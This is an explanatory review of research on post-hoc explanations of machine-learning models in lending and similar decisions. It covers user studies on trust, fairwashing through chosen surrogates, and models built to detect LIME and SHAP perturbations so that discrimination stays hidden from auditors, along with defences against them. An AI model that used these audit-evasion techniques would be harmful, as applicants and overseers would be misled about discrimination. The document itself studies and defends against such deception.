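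One movie review shows how LIME could mislead a careful reader. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", made its output negative. LIME had given five words weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so its explanation gave readers no reason to expect that changing those words would matter. After students had seen explanations of various kinds, only seven of the 13 answers for this review were right.

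### Accepting wrong advice

A loan officer with an AI adviser needs to know when to overrule it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people decide this. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. About 100 people in each group completed the task, and those judging reviews learned after each one whether they had been right.

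Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. No automatic method could explain the logic answers well, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. This meant participants could see a reason to accept the AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Written explanations from language models carry a similar risk, since people tend to believe plausible-sounding text without checking it closely, according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

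On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they therefore learned to rely on it less.

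These effects can cancel out, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI is right in 84 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and explanations lead people to accept 97% of its right answers instead of 95%, and 50% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. People then gain 1.7 correct decisions and lose 1.6. If the AI were right in 95 cases, they would gain 1.9 and lose only 0.5, so explanations would appear to help even though they had made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

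Bansal and colleagues found that in nearly all earlier studies that reported benefits, the AI was much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than with their help. On one set of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51%, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%.

The researchers also tried showing people arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the recommendations it was unsure about, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People still liked a version with hand-picked highlights. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

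*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons behind such effects in an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations based on local feature attributions made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer people abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it responsible for the decision, and both were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects on accepting correct advice. They assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility, so it is less certain that these caused the change in behaviour.

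### Explanations with no content

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to comply with a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same holds for software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, and received no explanation, a real one or an empty one. A lender giving an empty explanation might say, "We refused your application because of the result of our assessment."

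Eiband and colleagues reported that empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could have missed a considerable difference. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 60-person experiment by Nourani and colleagues, which found that meaningless explanations can make it harder for people to judge how well a system performs.

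Larger experiments have used explanations that had content but were wrong or potentially misleading. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people worked with an unreliable system on a task they could hardly judge for themselves. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, found that incorrect explanations affected how much participants relied on an AI and how well they performed with it.

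*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's predictions. Those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations of the predictions were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants generally favoured their own intuitions. The explanations may have failed to persuade because of the kind of task, since most people have opinions about pop songs and can compare them with the AI's. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study fit the same pattern. People in both studies could judge the AI's answer, but neither study provides evidence that they could tell whether the explanation was faithful.

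### When explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI's advice and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who had the advice without an explanation. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

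Even this estimate may be too high. Explanations added 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Feature attributions added 0.11, examples added 0.07, and descriptions of what would change the output added −0.02, but the differences between the three types could be due to chance.

Explanations can help in some cases even if their average benefit is small. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that experts performed better on inspection tasks when given heatmaps that marked the relevant parts of an image. These heatmaps show experts where to look for defects themselves, so they can be useful even if they give an incomplete account of how the model works.

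*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. AI has far outperformed people on this kind of task, so some of the gain may have come from people accepting more of its advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive results, but that explainability and information about uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

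People may need feedback on the right answers to benefit from AI explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the margin of error included zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

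The comparison also doesn't isolate what explanations contribute. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews, people received feedback and did better with the AI than people or the AI did alone, but they did just as well with the AI when they saw no explanations.

Feedback of this kind is often unavailable outside the laboratory. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant like Ms Lane would have done so. Even with complete repayment records, the loan officer could check only whether the model's predictions were right, not whether the model had refused her because of her job or her postcode.

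## Can a company pick an explanation that hides discrimination?

The lender misled Ms Lane by accident when its analyst chose the rule about time in the job. A lender that knew about the three postcodes could have misled her on purpose by fitting many surrogates to the model and showing her one that looked fair. It would not have had to change the model or any of its decisions.

### Same fidelity, different gaps

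Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on 10 of these 200 decisions has a fidelity of 95%, but its parity gap depends on which 10 decisions differ.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 | 40 | 20 points | |
| Surrogate A refuses five more men and approves five more women | 55 | 45 | 10 points | 95% |
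| Surrogate B makes errors that cancel out within each group | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 95% |
| Surrogate C approves five more men and refuses five more women | 65 | 35 | 30 points | 95% |

A company that shows people surrogate A halves the apparent gap and can truthfully report a fidelity of 95%.

When the two groups are the same size, each percentage point of fidelity the company gives up can reduce the gap by 2 points. The reduction can be larger when one group is smaller. If only 20 of the 200 applicants were women, approving one more woman would reduce the gap by 5 points, so a surrogate that approved two more women than the model did would reduce it by 10 points with a fidelity of 99%. In general, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on a share d of all cases can reduce the gap by at most d/p, where p is the smaller group's share of the cases.

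The same formula limits how much of a gap a company can hide. At Ms Lane's lender, 40% of the applicants belong to the ethnic minority and the gap is 50 points. A surrogate with 95% fidelity could reduce the apparent gap by at most 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 points, so it would still show a gap of at least 37.5 points.

A surrogate is a short set of rules, so the company cannot choose the ten decisions one by one and has to find rules whose errors happen to hide the discrimination. It usually has many rules to choose from, because features such as income, savings and time in the job can partly replace one another. With 28 yes-or-no conditions, there are over 300,000 ways to write a list of three if-then rules and a default answer. Many of these lists are equivalent and most fit badly, but those that fit almost as well as the best one can still differ in which decisions they get wrong. Researchers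 call this group of near-best models a Rashomon set.

### Searching for fair-looking rules

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) automated the search in *Fairwashing* to show how easy it would be. Their program, LaundryML, looks for a short list of if-then rules that agrees with the model as often as possible and has as small a gap as possible. The user decides how much weight to give the gap. After finding the best list, the program bans one of that list's conditions and searches again to find a different one. It repeats this to produce a collection of lists, and the company picks the one that suits it.

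The researchers tried this on random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. The models were trained on the Adult Income data, where the protected attribute was sex, and the COMPAS data, where it was race.

In the first scenario, a group of people complains and the company has to give one explanation for all their cases. The researchers produced 50 lists at each of 12 settings, kept those with a gap no more than half the model's, and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

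| Data | Model's gap | Gap of chosen rules | Fidelity | Importance rank of protected attribute, model → rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 | 2nd → last |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 | 5th → 13th |

The importance ranks come from FairML, an auditing tool that estimates how much a model's outputs depend on each feature. Someone who ran it on the chosen rules alone would conclude that sex and race hardly mattered.

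The Adult Income result is the stronger of the two, but its fidelity of 0.908 is less impressive than it sounds because most people in the data earn less than $50,000. A rule that predicted a low income for everyone would have no gap and would probably match the model's predictions in most cases. On COMPAS, the chosen rules' predictions differed from the model's for about one defendant in four. A reader who asked for the fidelity might well reject these rules, since all of Craven and Shavlik's trees matched their networks much more closely.

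In the second scenario, one person complains. The researchers defined a person's neighbourhood as the 10% of the group most similar to that person. They took 2,634 women from Adult Income and 285 Black defendants from COMPAS who had received unfavourable predictions and whose neighbourhoods showed a gap of more than 5 points. For each person, they searched for rules that gave that person the same outcome as the model and had the smallest gap in the neighbourhood.

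For each of the women, they found rules with no gap when they weighted the gap most heavily. For each defendant, they found rules with at most half the model's gap.

This test was easy to pass because the chosen rules had to match the model only for the person who complained. The rule "refuse everyone" would match any refusal and have no gap between groups. But a real applicant can check little more than the test did. Ms Lane knows that the lender refused her and that the rule about time in the job gives the same result, but she does not know how the model treated people like her.

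### New people and new models

Rules chosen to suit one group of complainants might fail when other people complain. In the 2019 experiments, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this with four datasets, four kinds of black-box model and three kinds of surrogate. This time they set a limit on the surrogate's unfairness and looked for the highest fidelity within it. They measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap and three measures that compare the model's error rates between groups.

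The table gives their results for logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the model. The fidelity figures hold for all four measures of unfairness.

| Data | Groups compared | Models' demographic parity gap | Fidelity of surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Women and men | 0.16 to 0.17 | above 92% |
| Marketing by a Portuguese bank | Ages 30 to 60 and all others | 0.09 to 0.10 | above 96% |
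| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.24 to 0.28 | above 81% |
| Credit card default in Taiwan | Women and men | 0.02 to 0.03 | above 90% |

The Taiwanese result means little because the models' gap was only 2 or 3 points before anyone tried to hide it. COMPAS had the largest gap to hide and the lowest fidelity. But the surrogates made to look fair had only slightly lower fidelity than surrogates fitted with no limit on unfairness, so a reader could not take low fidelity as a sign of manipulation.

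The surrogates did almost as well on people outside the data used to fit them. A company could therefore prepare one flattering set of rules and use it to answer later complaints.

The surrogates often carried over to other models too, which matters because companies regularly update their models. In one example from Adult Income, a surrogate fitted to a neural network agreed with it on 95% of cases and with three other models on 93% to 95%. This is not very surprising, since all four models learned from the same data and were about equally accurate. If an old and a new model agree on 95% of cases, any surrogate with 95% fidelity to the old one must have at least 90% fidelity to the new one.

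That example is also weak evidence that a surrogate that makes a model look fairer carries over. The researchers limited the surrogate's difference in false positive rates to 0.05, where a false positive is a low earner predicted to be a high earner. The models' own difference was only about 0.06, so the surrogate made them look barely fairer than they were. In some other combinations of model, data and fairness measure, no surrogate carried over within the limit.

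### Measuring how much room a company has

High fidelity does not rule out fairwashing, so Aïvodji and colleagues propose that an investigator set a level of fidelity and find the smallest and largest gaps that any surrogate at that level can have. In the example of the 200 applicants, the gap at 95% fidelity can range from 10 to 30 points if the ten disagreements can fall anywhere. The further the smallest gap is below the model's own, the more a company can make the model look fairer than it is.

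The researchers calculated this range for neural networks explained by logistic regression, at fidelities from 70% to 98%. It was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income.

The range depends on which kind of surrogate the investigator considers, and a company might use another kind. A wide range also shows only that a company could have picked a misleading surrogate, not that it did. An investigator needs the model's decisions to calculate the range, and anyone who has those decisions and knows each applicant's sex can find the model's gap directly by counting approvals. Fairwashing of this kind therefore works best on people who see the surrogate's rules but not the model's decisions.

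### Choosing among true explanations

A company can also mislead people with explanations that are correct. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, and there are usually many such changes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a lender tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender says it prefers explanations that change as few features as possible, so it should have given her the explanation about gender.

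Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the company's real criterion. A company can hide this by choosing the criterion after it has seen the results. They illustrate this with another applicant, a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan are:

- being a man and earning €28,000
- earning €26,000 in a permanent job at the age of 31

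The first explanation changes two features and the second changes three, so the company would pick the first if it prefers fewer changes. The company could instead prefer the smallest total change, after rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. Being a man and having a permanent job then each count as a change of 1. The extra income counts as 0.3 in the first explanation and 0.1 in the second, and the extra year of age counts as 0.2.

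distance of the first = √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04

distance of the second = √(1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 1.02

The second explanation now wins, and it does not mention sex. Both criteria are standard, so the company could defend either.

SHAP also leaves a company room to choose among explanations. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used SHAP twice to explain the same model's income prediction for the same person, using data from a US census survey. Age was the most important feature when they gave SHAP the person's exact age, but it fell to fifth place when they grouped ages into 12 equal bands and replaced each age with a typical value for its band.

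They then used a search algorithm to find the age bands that made age look least important. In these tests, the attributions still added up to the model's decision for at least 88% of people. In a test on public health insurance, putting Black and white people into a single category reduced the apparent importance of race almost to zero, and the attributions still matched the model's decision for 98% of people.

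### Selection without intent

An honest analyst could make any of these choices. Analysts often group ages to make a chart easier to read, and merge racial categories that contain few people. They may also try several surrogates and keep the one that seems most sensible, which can mean discarding rules that mention sex because they look like mistakes. People in Krishna and colleagues' study often relied on intuition in a similar way.

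Choosing the most sensible-looking surrogate can considerably understate a model's gap in approval rates. Suppose an analyst fits five surrogates to a model that approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogates' gaps are spread at random between 10 and 30 points. If the most sensible-looking surrogate also has the smallest gap, the analyst will report a gap of about 13 points on average, although the model's is 20.

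Chance can also make selected explanations look normal. Hinns and colleagues tested DiCE, a tool that finds counterfactual explanations by changing features at random until the decision flips. They ran it on a model of the Adult Income data, with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the explanations found under the ban changed fewer features on average, even though the ban should have made short explanations harder to find. This happened because DiCE stops at the first change that works rather than searching for the best one.

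*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of selection to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with a statistically significant result. Unlike Ms Lane's lender, the analyst it describes chooses among models as well as explanations. Software that automatically builds and compares models makes it easy to end up with a convenient explanation, "deliberately or not".

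Such software searched for an hour on each of 23 datasets for models that were more accurate than a standard random forest but did not rank the forest's most important feature in their top three. It found none for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model ranked that feature below the top three. An analyst's choices may therefore have little effect on the explanation for one dataset but determine it for another.

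### Evidence from real companies

There appears to be no documented case of a company choosing a surrogate to hide discrimination. Such a case would be hard to discover because the surrogates a company rejected would normally stay in its own files. The closest evidence concerns lenders that gave poorly checked reasons and an advertising platform that showed only some of the reasons.

US lenders must tell refused applicants the specific reasons for the decision. In *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, describes examinations of car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not checked whether their method of selecting reasons for refusal letters was accurate. In the report, the Bureau doesn't accuse them of choosing reasons to hide discrimination, and it doesn't establish that the reasons were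 wrong.

The examiners also reviewed credit card lenders' credit-scoring models, which contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. For most of these models, they found possible alternatives that predicted about as well with smaller disparities. The models were used to make decisions, not to explain other models, so the finding does not directly concern surrogates. But it suggests that models with similar accuracy and different disparities exist in real lending as well as in the public datasets researchers use.

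The student lender Earnest agreed to a $2.5 million settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest had failed to guard against unequal outcomes in its lending and had sent inaccurate and non-specific refusal notices. These are allegations, and inaccurate notices could result from carelessness rather than an attempt to hide discrimination.

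Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button is the clearest documented example of how selection can hide a reason, although it involved no surrogate. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought ads aimed at volunteers and recorded the explanations Facebook gave them. In 79 experiments, they targeted people by two or three attributes, such as interests, but the explanations never showed more than one. When two attributes were of the same type, all 52 explanations they collected showed the more common one.

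An advertiser could therefore target people by a sensitive attribute and hide it by adding a very common one, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. Users would see a true but nearly uninformative reason. Andreou and colleagues did not believe that Facebook meant to mislead anyone. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it reviews every advertisement before publication and aims to catch advertisers who try to hide their targeting during that review.

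## Can a discriminatory model be made to look fair when it is explained?

A company that explains its own model can choose an explanation that makes the model look fair. An investigator can prevent this by running LIME or SHAP on the model herself. But the company can still build a model that discriminates against real people and shows no bias on the artificial cases these tools generate.

### Telling artificial cases from real ones

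LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered copies of a real case, and many of these copies combine values that never occur together. Such inconsistent copies become easier to spot as the number of related features grows. Suppose a loan application contains ten pairs of linked answers, such as monthly and annual income, and an altered copy keeps each pair consistent half the time. Only about one copy in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will be consistent throughout.

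Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a company could exploit this. Their deceptive model uses a detector to judge whether a case is real. A discriminatory model decides the cases that look real, and a harmless model decides the rest.

If Ms Lane's lender did this, it would still refuse every real applicant from the three postcodes. It might decide artificial-looking applications by something harmless, such as whether the applicant had applied online. LIME would then report that applying online mattered most. This would be true of the altered copies but not of Ms Lane's refusal.

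Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this deception to the "dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars' software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

The same weakness can produce misleading explanations even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics point out that a model can be perfectly accurate on real data and still get highly misleading SHAP values because of its outputs on inputs unlike that data. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this, since they use only real cases.

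### Models that decided only by race or sex

Slack and colleagues tested the most extreme kind of discrimination. Their COMPAS model classed every African American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. Their German Credit model decided by sex alone. Their third model used Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. It predicted whether a community had a high rate of violent crime based on its share of white residents.

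For cases that looked artificial, the models used a decoy, an innocuous feature that the explanations were meant to identify as the reason for the predictions. In German Credit, this was the loan repayment rate as a percentage of income. In the other two datasets, it was a column of random zeros and ones that the researchers had added.

LIME and SHAP easily identified the protected attribute when the discriminatory models were not disguised. The table shows how often an innocuous feature replaced it as the top-ranked feature when the models were disguised, measured on cases set aside for testing. The last column shows how often the disguised model in the SHAP tests made the same decision as the original.

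| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with original model in SHAP tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the LIME tests, the disguised models made the same decisions as the originals on every real case. But for one COMPAS defendant, disguising the model changed LIME's weight on race from −0.42 to 0 and its weight on the decoy feature from 0 to 0.42.

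The SHAP results are less impressive, because the detectors in those tests mistook many real cases for artificial ones. On Communities and Crime, the disguised model disagreed with the original on 25% of real cases. A random decoy agrees with the original about half the time by chance, so the decoy probably decided the predictions for about half of the real communities. SHAP's explanations were therefore partly correct inEattributing predictions to the decoy. By the same reasoning, the decoy decided about 18% of the COMPAS cases.

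SHAP was also harder to mislead when the harmless model used two random decoys, giving one output if they matched and the other if they differed. LIME ranked the two decoys first and second in nearly every case, but the attack moved race out of first place in SHAP's rankings for only 67% of COMPAS defendants and 71% of communities.

Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and the average. Neither decoy is informative without the other, so they split the attribution. Suppose SHAP has 0.5 to divide and gives 0.2 to race because some altered copies are mistaken for real data. A single decoy would get the remaining 0.3 and rank above race, but two decoys would get 0.15 each and rank below it.

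Models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, and those designed to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME. LIME's standard code groups numerical features into bands, and the researchers turned this off, so the standard version might respond differently. But changing LIME's kernel width did not stop the models from misleading it.

The disguise also leaves the decisions on real people almost unchanged, so counting the COMPAS model's decisions by race would still show the large gap.

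Other kinds of explanation also have weaknesses. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues studied gradient-based methods, which use how steeply a model's output changes with each input. They found that tiny changes to an input could greatly alter the explanation while barely affecting the prediction. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja report that Dimanov and colleagues retrained neural networks so that a chosen feature looked much less important, while the networks performed about as well as before.

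### Making the artificial cases more realistic

The most direct defence is to make altered copies that a detector cannot distinguish from real cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the usual sampling with generators, programs that learn patterns in real data and produce new cases that follow them. To make the test harder, they also used these generators to train the deceptive models' detectors. They counted how often the explanations ranked the protected attribute first.

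The most effective generator, which used decision trees, made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. That dataset has 100 features, many of them shares of the population that must add up to 100%, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators failed to reproduce these strict relationships. A generator based on a neural network made LIME less robust than before, probably because its settings were poorly chosen.

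SHAP also did best with the tree-based generator but was still easier to mislead than the improved LIME. SHAP still combines generated values with the real person's values, which can create unrealistic cases. IME, an older way of estimating Shapley values, was the most robust method and did well even with its ordinary sampling.

A cautious company might use the discriminatory model only when its detector was very confident that a case was real. In tests on COMPAS, the improved tools then identified race less often, but still often enough to warn an investigator. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that even a few correct explanations could alert an investigator. In the original SHAP test on COMPAS, SHAP still ranked race as the most important feature for 16% of defendants.

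Another approach is to compare each person with similar people. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to similar real cases when it fills in missing values. They ran a small test on ten COMPAS defendants, using a deceptive model like the one above. The decoy had no effect on the explanations, and race got a larger share of the credit than under Kernel SHAP. They also found that detectors did much worse when the filled-in values came from close neighbours.

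However, Neighbourhood SHAP measures something different from ordinary SHAP. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals on a hot day. Ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive attribution because people rent more bicycles on warm days than on cold ones. Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a negative attribution because, among hot days, rentals fall as the temperature rises.

This change could hide discrimination. If all the applicants most similar to Ms Lane live in the same postcode as her, replacing her postcode with theirs changes nothing, so a very local version would assign no importance to postcode. An investigator would need to include some applicants from elsewhere, though this would make the combinations less realistic.

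Taufiq and colleagues developed ManifoldShap, which fills in missing features independently, as Kernel SHAP does, but ignores combinations that a detector classifies as unrealistic. They tested it on 500 cases from each of the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets, using decoys correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a decoy first. The methods that filled in features independently or conditionally both ranked a decoy first more often than they ranked race first.

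That test favoured the defence, because the deceptive models switched to the decoys in exactly the region that ManifoldShap excluded. A real company would use its own detector, which might classify different cases as realistic than ManifoldShap does.

ManifoldShap also makes some mistakes that ordinary SHAP does not. In another experiment, the model used only the first of two strongly correlated features. ManifoldShap wrongly ranked the unused feature higher in 4% of cases, whereas independent filling-in never did. After the researchers changed the model's outputs on unrealistic cases, the error rate rose to about 10% for ManifoldShap and more than 50% for independent filling-in. Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which users can adjust by choosing how unusual a case must be before the tool excludes it.

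Every tool that relies only on realistic cases faces this trade-off to some degree. In the earlier example, where a permitted and a prohibited feature are always equal, an investigator who excludes impossible cases avoids deceptive answers to them, but she also loses the only evidence of which feature the model uses.

Researchers are still developing defences that keep queries close to real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) recommends this approach, and *LIME-LLM* (2026) applies it to text. Ordinary LIME deletes words, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", whereas LIME-LLM uses a language model to write fluent alternatives. This is meant to improve the surrogate's fidelity, but more natural text might also be harder for a deceptive model to distinguish from real inputs.

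### Checking whether the model changes its behaviour

An investigator can also look for signs that a model treats altered copies differently. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), Carmichael and Scheirer compare each decision with the model's decisions on the most similar real cases. They give each decision the score

score = distance to cases with the other decision / (distance to cases with the other decision + distance to cases with the same decision)

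Suppose a model approves an altered application. Among the application's nearest real neighbours, the refused ones are at a typical distance of 1 and the approved ones at a distance of 3. The score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which is low because the neighbours that got the opposite decision are closer. If altered copies score much lower than real cases, the model may have been designed to look fair when it is explained.

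Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues. The table shows how much more unusual decisions were on altered copies than on real cases. Higher numbers are more suspicious.

| Data | LIME, no deception | LIME, deception | SHAP, no deception | SHAP, deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
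| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

A suitable cut-off catches every deceptive model without false alarms. For SHAP, it can be anything from 0 to 0.12, but for LIME it has to be between 0.11 and 0.12. An investigator would have to choose the cut-off before knowing which models were deceptive, and LIME's narrow range could easily disappear on other data.

All the models in these tests followed simple rules. An ordinary complex model may also behave strangely on unrealistic inputs, which could cause false alarms. A model that used its disguise less often would be harder to detect but would also hide less of its discrimination.

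Carmichael and Scheirer also used the scores to repair explanations. They discarded altered copies with suspiciously low scores and generated replacements until they had enough for LIME or SHAP. The resulting explanations nearly matched those the tools gave when there was no deception, and race reappeared among the most important features on COMPAS. The method needs a set of real cases, but it worked nearly as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* examines a related check, in which an investigator compares a company's answers with cases whose true outcomes she already knows.

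Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, test the explanation instead of the model. Their method, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and finds the real cases that are most similar in those features to the case being explained. It then uses the model's outputs for those similar cases to predict the model's output for the case being explained. If the COMPAS model decides only by race, a defendant's race is enough to predict its decision, while a random decoy feature predicts it only about as well as chance.

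Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected this type of deception every time. Deletion tests are less reliable here because they also depend on altered inputs, so a model that distorts LIME's explanations can also distort the test results.

AXE has the same weakness as other methods that use only real cases, because a decoy that closely follows race will also predict the model's decisions well. For the two features that are always equal, AXE would give the correct and the false explanation the same perfect score. It would also give a high score to the explanation Ms Lane received, since time in the job predicts 95% of the lender's decisions.

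### Uncertainty estimates and combined scores

Some improvements to LIME and SHAP make their results more reliable but don't protect them from deception. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give a range of plausible values for each feature's importance. Both methods also estimate how many more altered copies are needed to narrow the range to a chosen width. Halving the width takes about four times as many copies.

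The researchers calculated 95% ranges from 100 altered copies and checked whether those ranges contained the values obtained from 10,000 copies. Across COMPAS, German Credit and two image sets, BayesLIME's ranges contained them 91% to 97% of the time and BayesSHAP's 88% to 98%. Explanations of similar cases were also 53% more stable on average than with ordinary LIME and SHAP, although BayesSHAP did not improve stability significantly on German Credit.

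These ranges measure the uncertainty from using a limited number of altered copies. If the model behaves deceptively on the copies, using more of them only narrows the range around the wrong answer. An investigator could wrongly conclude, with great confidence, that race has a weight of zero. The researchers expect both methods to be vulnerable unless the sampling changes.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried combining LIME and SHAP. They first repeated the original COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results, including a difference in how the tools fail. LIME keeps identifying race until the deceptive model's detector becomes fairly accurate, then fails abruptly. SHAP starts to fail when the detector is less accurate, but declines more gradually.

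SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. In tests on COMPAS, it identified race reliably over a wider range of detector accuracy than either tool alone. Beyond that range, its performance declined gradually. But Chauhan and colleagues used detectors designed for LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need one designed for SHLIME. They also did not test whether SHLIME explains ordinary models as well as LIME and SHAP do.

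Multiplying the two scores can also discard useful evidence. If a model misleads LIME completely, LIME gives race a score of zero, and the product is zero however much importance SHAP gives to race. An investigator who compared the two explanations would at least see that they disagreed, but this would not prove deception, because LIME and SHAP often disagree about ordinary models too.

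## What can an auditor or a court establish from such explanations?

A lender may later have to defend a refusal it has explained, so it has reason to prefer an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for complaint. If Ms Lane learned that her postcode had decided her application, for example, she could complain of discrimination. An auditor or judge who receives the same explanation as the applicant must work out how much it proves.

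### When the explainer is an opponent

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When developers debug their own model, or a company builds a skin-cancer tool with doctors, everyone wants the explanation to be right. The setting is adversarial when the parties want different things, as a bank and an applicant it has refused do. Bordt and colleagues think post-hoc explanations can be useful in cooperative settings but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

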